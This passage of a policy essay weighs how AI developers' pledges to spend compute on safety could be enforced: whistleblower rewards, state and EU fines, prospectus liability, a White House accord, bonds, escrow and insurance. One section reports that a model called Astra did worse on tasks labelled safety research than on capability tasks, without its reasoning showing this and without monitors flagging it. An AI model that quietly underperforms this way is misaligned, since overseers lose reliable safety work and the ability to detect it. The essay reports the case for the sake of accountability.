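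He models the rewards on the bounty programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Ideally, companies would expect to be caught and would not break the rules, so few people would collect a bounty.

A small increase in employees' willingness to report violations can greatly reduce the forfeit needed. Suppose 20 people know that a developer is breaking its pledge, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 18%. If a reward raises each person's chance to 5%, the overall chance rises to 64%, and the necessary forfeit falls by more than two thirds. Real employees probably don't decide independently, since they talk to one another and fear the same manager.

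The reward must also outweigh what an employee could lose. Someone with $5 million of company shares and a promising career would not risk both for 10% of a $1 million fine. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees from retaliation for reporting dangers but does not pay them. Very large rewards, such as $600 million for 10% of a $6 billion forfeit, have other problems. Brundage warns that a badly designed programme could lead people to create violations in order to report them, or to leak dangerous technology.

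### Spending and safety achieved

Even a perfect record of compute would show only how much a developer used. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave its model Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as capability research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. In most of the work sessions that first alerted OpenAI's researchers, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

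An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model may have found the tasks dubious but not wanted to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, a developer that relied on such a model for safety research would get less from the same number of chip-hours, and its compute account would look the same.

The embedded evaluators at OpenAI come closer to measuring safety itself, because they test claims about how the models behave. But their methods are less settled than counting chip-hours, and Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A developer could also make a forfeit depend on results, such as whether its models commit any serious break-ins, but it might then lose through bad luck despite careful work. A spending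 pledge is easier to enforce fairly, but it reveals less than an evaluation about what the spending achieved.

### What a developer could gain by cheating

To judge whether a penalty is large enough, we need to estimate roughly what a developer gains by breaking its pledge. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and it had spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half. If that proportion held, its computing would cost about $37 billion a year. A developer with that computing budget that pledged 10% of its compute and delivered 6% would free up about $1.5 billion worth of compute a year for other uses.

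The $1.5 billion figure is only a rough guide to the gain. Compute is scarce, so the developer might earn more than that from the extra compute, and the gain would be larger still if the compute kept it ahead of a rival. But the developer would also lose whatever the missing safety research was worth to it.

The gain also grows quickly. Inc. Russia, citing a Reuters report on Anthropic's draft prospectus, reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Four per cent of that would have been only $293 million, so a penalty that was large enough in 2025 could have been far too small a year later.

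The table compares a gain of $1.5 billion with several penalties, assuming that a developer that is caught keeps the gain and pays the penalty immediately.

| Penalty | Most the developer would lose | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | $1 million per violation | Too small even if detection is certain |
| RAISE Act, New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Too small even if detection is certain |
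| AI Act, European Union | 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion | About 75% |
| Liability for a false prospectus | $7.8 billion, if the shares fell from $83 to $75 | About 19% |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | No chance is high enough |
| A $6 billion bond | $6 billion | 25% |

### State and European fines

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. As a first step, Dean and Larsen recommend including compute accounts in this framework, so that a false account would break the law. But even if each of a year's 26 fortnightly reports were a separate violation, the fines would total at most $26 million, less than 2% of the gain. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has slightly higher fines, but they are also too small compared with the gain.

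A legal finding may still hurt a developer much more than the fine, because customers and investors would learn that it had lied. The laws also require developers to put their promises in writing, which gives outsiders something definite to check. However, a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. California can therefore punish a developer that promises 10% and delivers 6%, but not one that lowers its promise to 6% the next year. Anthropic was similarly free to drop its pledge to pause.

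For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the limit is based on revenue from the previous financial year, which favours the fastest-growing companies. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would have been limited to 3% of the $4.6 billion it earned in 2025, or $138 million.

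The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines for giving regulators misleading information, but it does not require developers to spend any particular share of compute on safety. A developer that quietly missed a voluntary target might not have broken the law unless it misreported the figure to regulators. A legal minimum would make spending below that level illegal, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes rules on how developers allocate compute. If the law made every developer spend the same share, that spending would no longer show which ones were careful, but it could still make their models safer.

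Illinois will require audits from 2028. A required audit helps mainly by making violations more likely to be detected. If it raised the chance of detection from 5% to 50%, the forfeit needed to deter a violation that gains a developer $1.5 billion would fall from $30 billion to $3 billion. Even $3 billion is thousands of times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

### False statements to investors

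Dean and Larsen want compute accounts to move as soon as possible to a channel that carries real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without having to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who sign the documents can be liable too, which helps when managers do not care what the company loses.

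Anthropic and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83. Suppose the prospectus had falsely stated that 10% of compute went to safety, and the shares fell to $75 when the truth came out. If the false statement caused the whole drop, investors could claim $8 a share, or about $7.8 billion in total.

This penalty depends on market sentiment, because investors cannot claim more than the difference between the offer price and the later value. If the shares had risen to $121 and the scandal brought them down to $100, they would still be above the $83 offer price, and nobody could recover anything under this rule. Buyers also have to trace their shares to the offering, which can be difficult once other shares are trading alongside them. They could instead sue under the general law against securities fraud, but they would have to show that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly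 ignored the possibility.

A more basic weakness is that the law compensates investors, who might not mind if a company spends less on safety than it claimed. The company then has more compute to sell, so its profits may be higher than investors expected. The share price would fall only if they feared lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of customers, or thought a disaster had become more likely. Someone who is hurt by an unsafe model but never owned shares gets nothing from this kind of lawsuit.

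A prospectus is also strongest as evidence of past facts. "Last year, 10% of our compute went to safety research" is either true or false, but a company can sincerely write "we intend to devote 10%" and abandon the plan a year later. Audited figures in each annual report would be more useful than a single promise at the time of the offering.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, together with OpenAI's president, signed an agreement with President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and give an internal team the power to make sure the controls work. The companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

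The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which could matter to a firm that wants government contracts or permits. But how severe that penalty would be depends on politics, and Trump has repeatedly said he does not want to hold the industry back. The wording is also loose enough that OpenAI, for example, could plausibly say its limited arrangement with Apollo and the others satisfied the accord, even though Altman had promised something stronger two weeks before the signing.

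### Bonds, escrow and insurance

A developer could set its own penalty for breaking a commitment by posting a bond. It would put money in *escrow*, where a third party holds it and pays it out according to agreed rules. If breaking the commitment would gain the developer $1.5 billion and the chance of detection is 25%, the bond would have to be $6 billion to deter it. Anthropic could have posted a bond of that size at the end of 2025, when it had $20.28 billion in available funds and short-term investments. If the money could have earned an extra five percentage points a year elsewhere, the bond would cost an honest developer $300 million a year.

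It would be better for a forfeited bond to go to a charity that has no role in the audit and that the developer had not already planned to support. The bond should not go to a rival or to the auditor, because either would then have a reason to falsely claim a breach.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and includes escrow among its more speculative options. But if the forfeit is too small, an aggressive government can promise restraint, wait until it is powerful, and then break its word. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today may later seem trivial if AI causes enormous economic growth. The people in charge and their aims may also change.

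Both points apply to companies. A $6 billion bond posted in 2026 would mean much less to a developer whose revenue had grown tenfold, and a new chief executive might be willing to forfeit it to win the race. The developer could put shares in escrow instead of cash. At the offer price, 5% of Anthropic was worth $70.3 billion, enough to deter the company from breaking its commitments for a $1.5 billion gain even if the chance of detection were only about 2%. The shares would gain value as the company grew, but a collapse in market sentiment could shrink the penalty just when the company was most tempted to save money. Losing 5% of the company because of an auditor's mistake would also be very harsh. The developer could limit that risk by forfeiting only a small part of the shares for each confirmed shortfall.

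Insurance is less suited to enforcing a promise. If an insurer pays the forfeit, the developer no longer loses it, and insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. But insurance against accidents could give outsiders information about safety. Suppose a policy pays $6 billion if a developer's model causes a certain kind of disaster. An insurer would have to charge at least $120 million a year if it put the yearly chance at 2%, and at least $1.2 billion if it put it at 20%. The premium would reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk, and the insurer would have good reason to inspect the developer's work because its own money is at stake. The premium would be a poor guide to the risk of the worst catastrophes, because an insurer that could not survive such a claim has little reason to price it accurately.

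Rivals might also want to post bonds together, so that each would lose money if it broke a joint promise to slow down. This would address Anthropic's objection that a lone pause does little good. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so the law firm stresses the need for government involvement and possibly new legislation. A developer that posts a bond on its own safety spending, without coordinating with competitors, should face much less antitrust risk.
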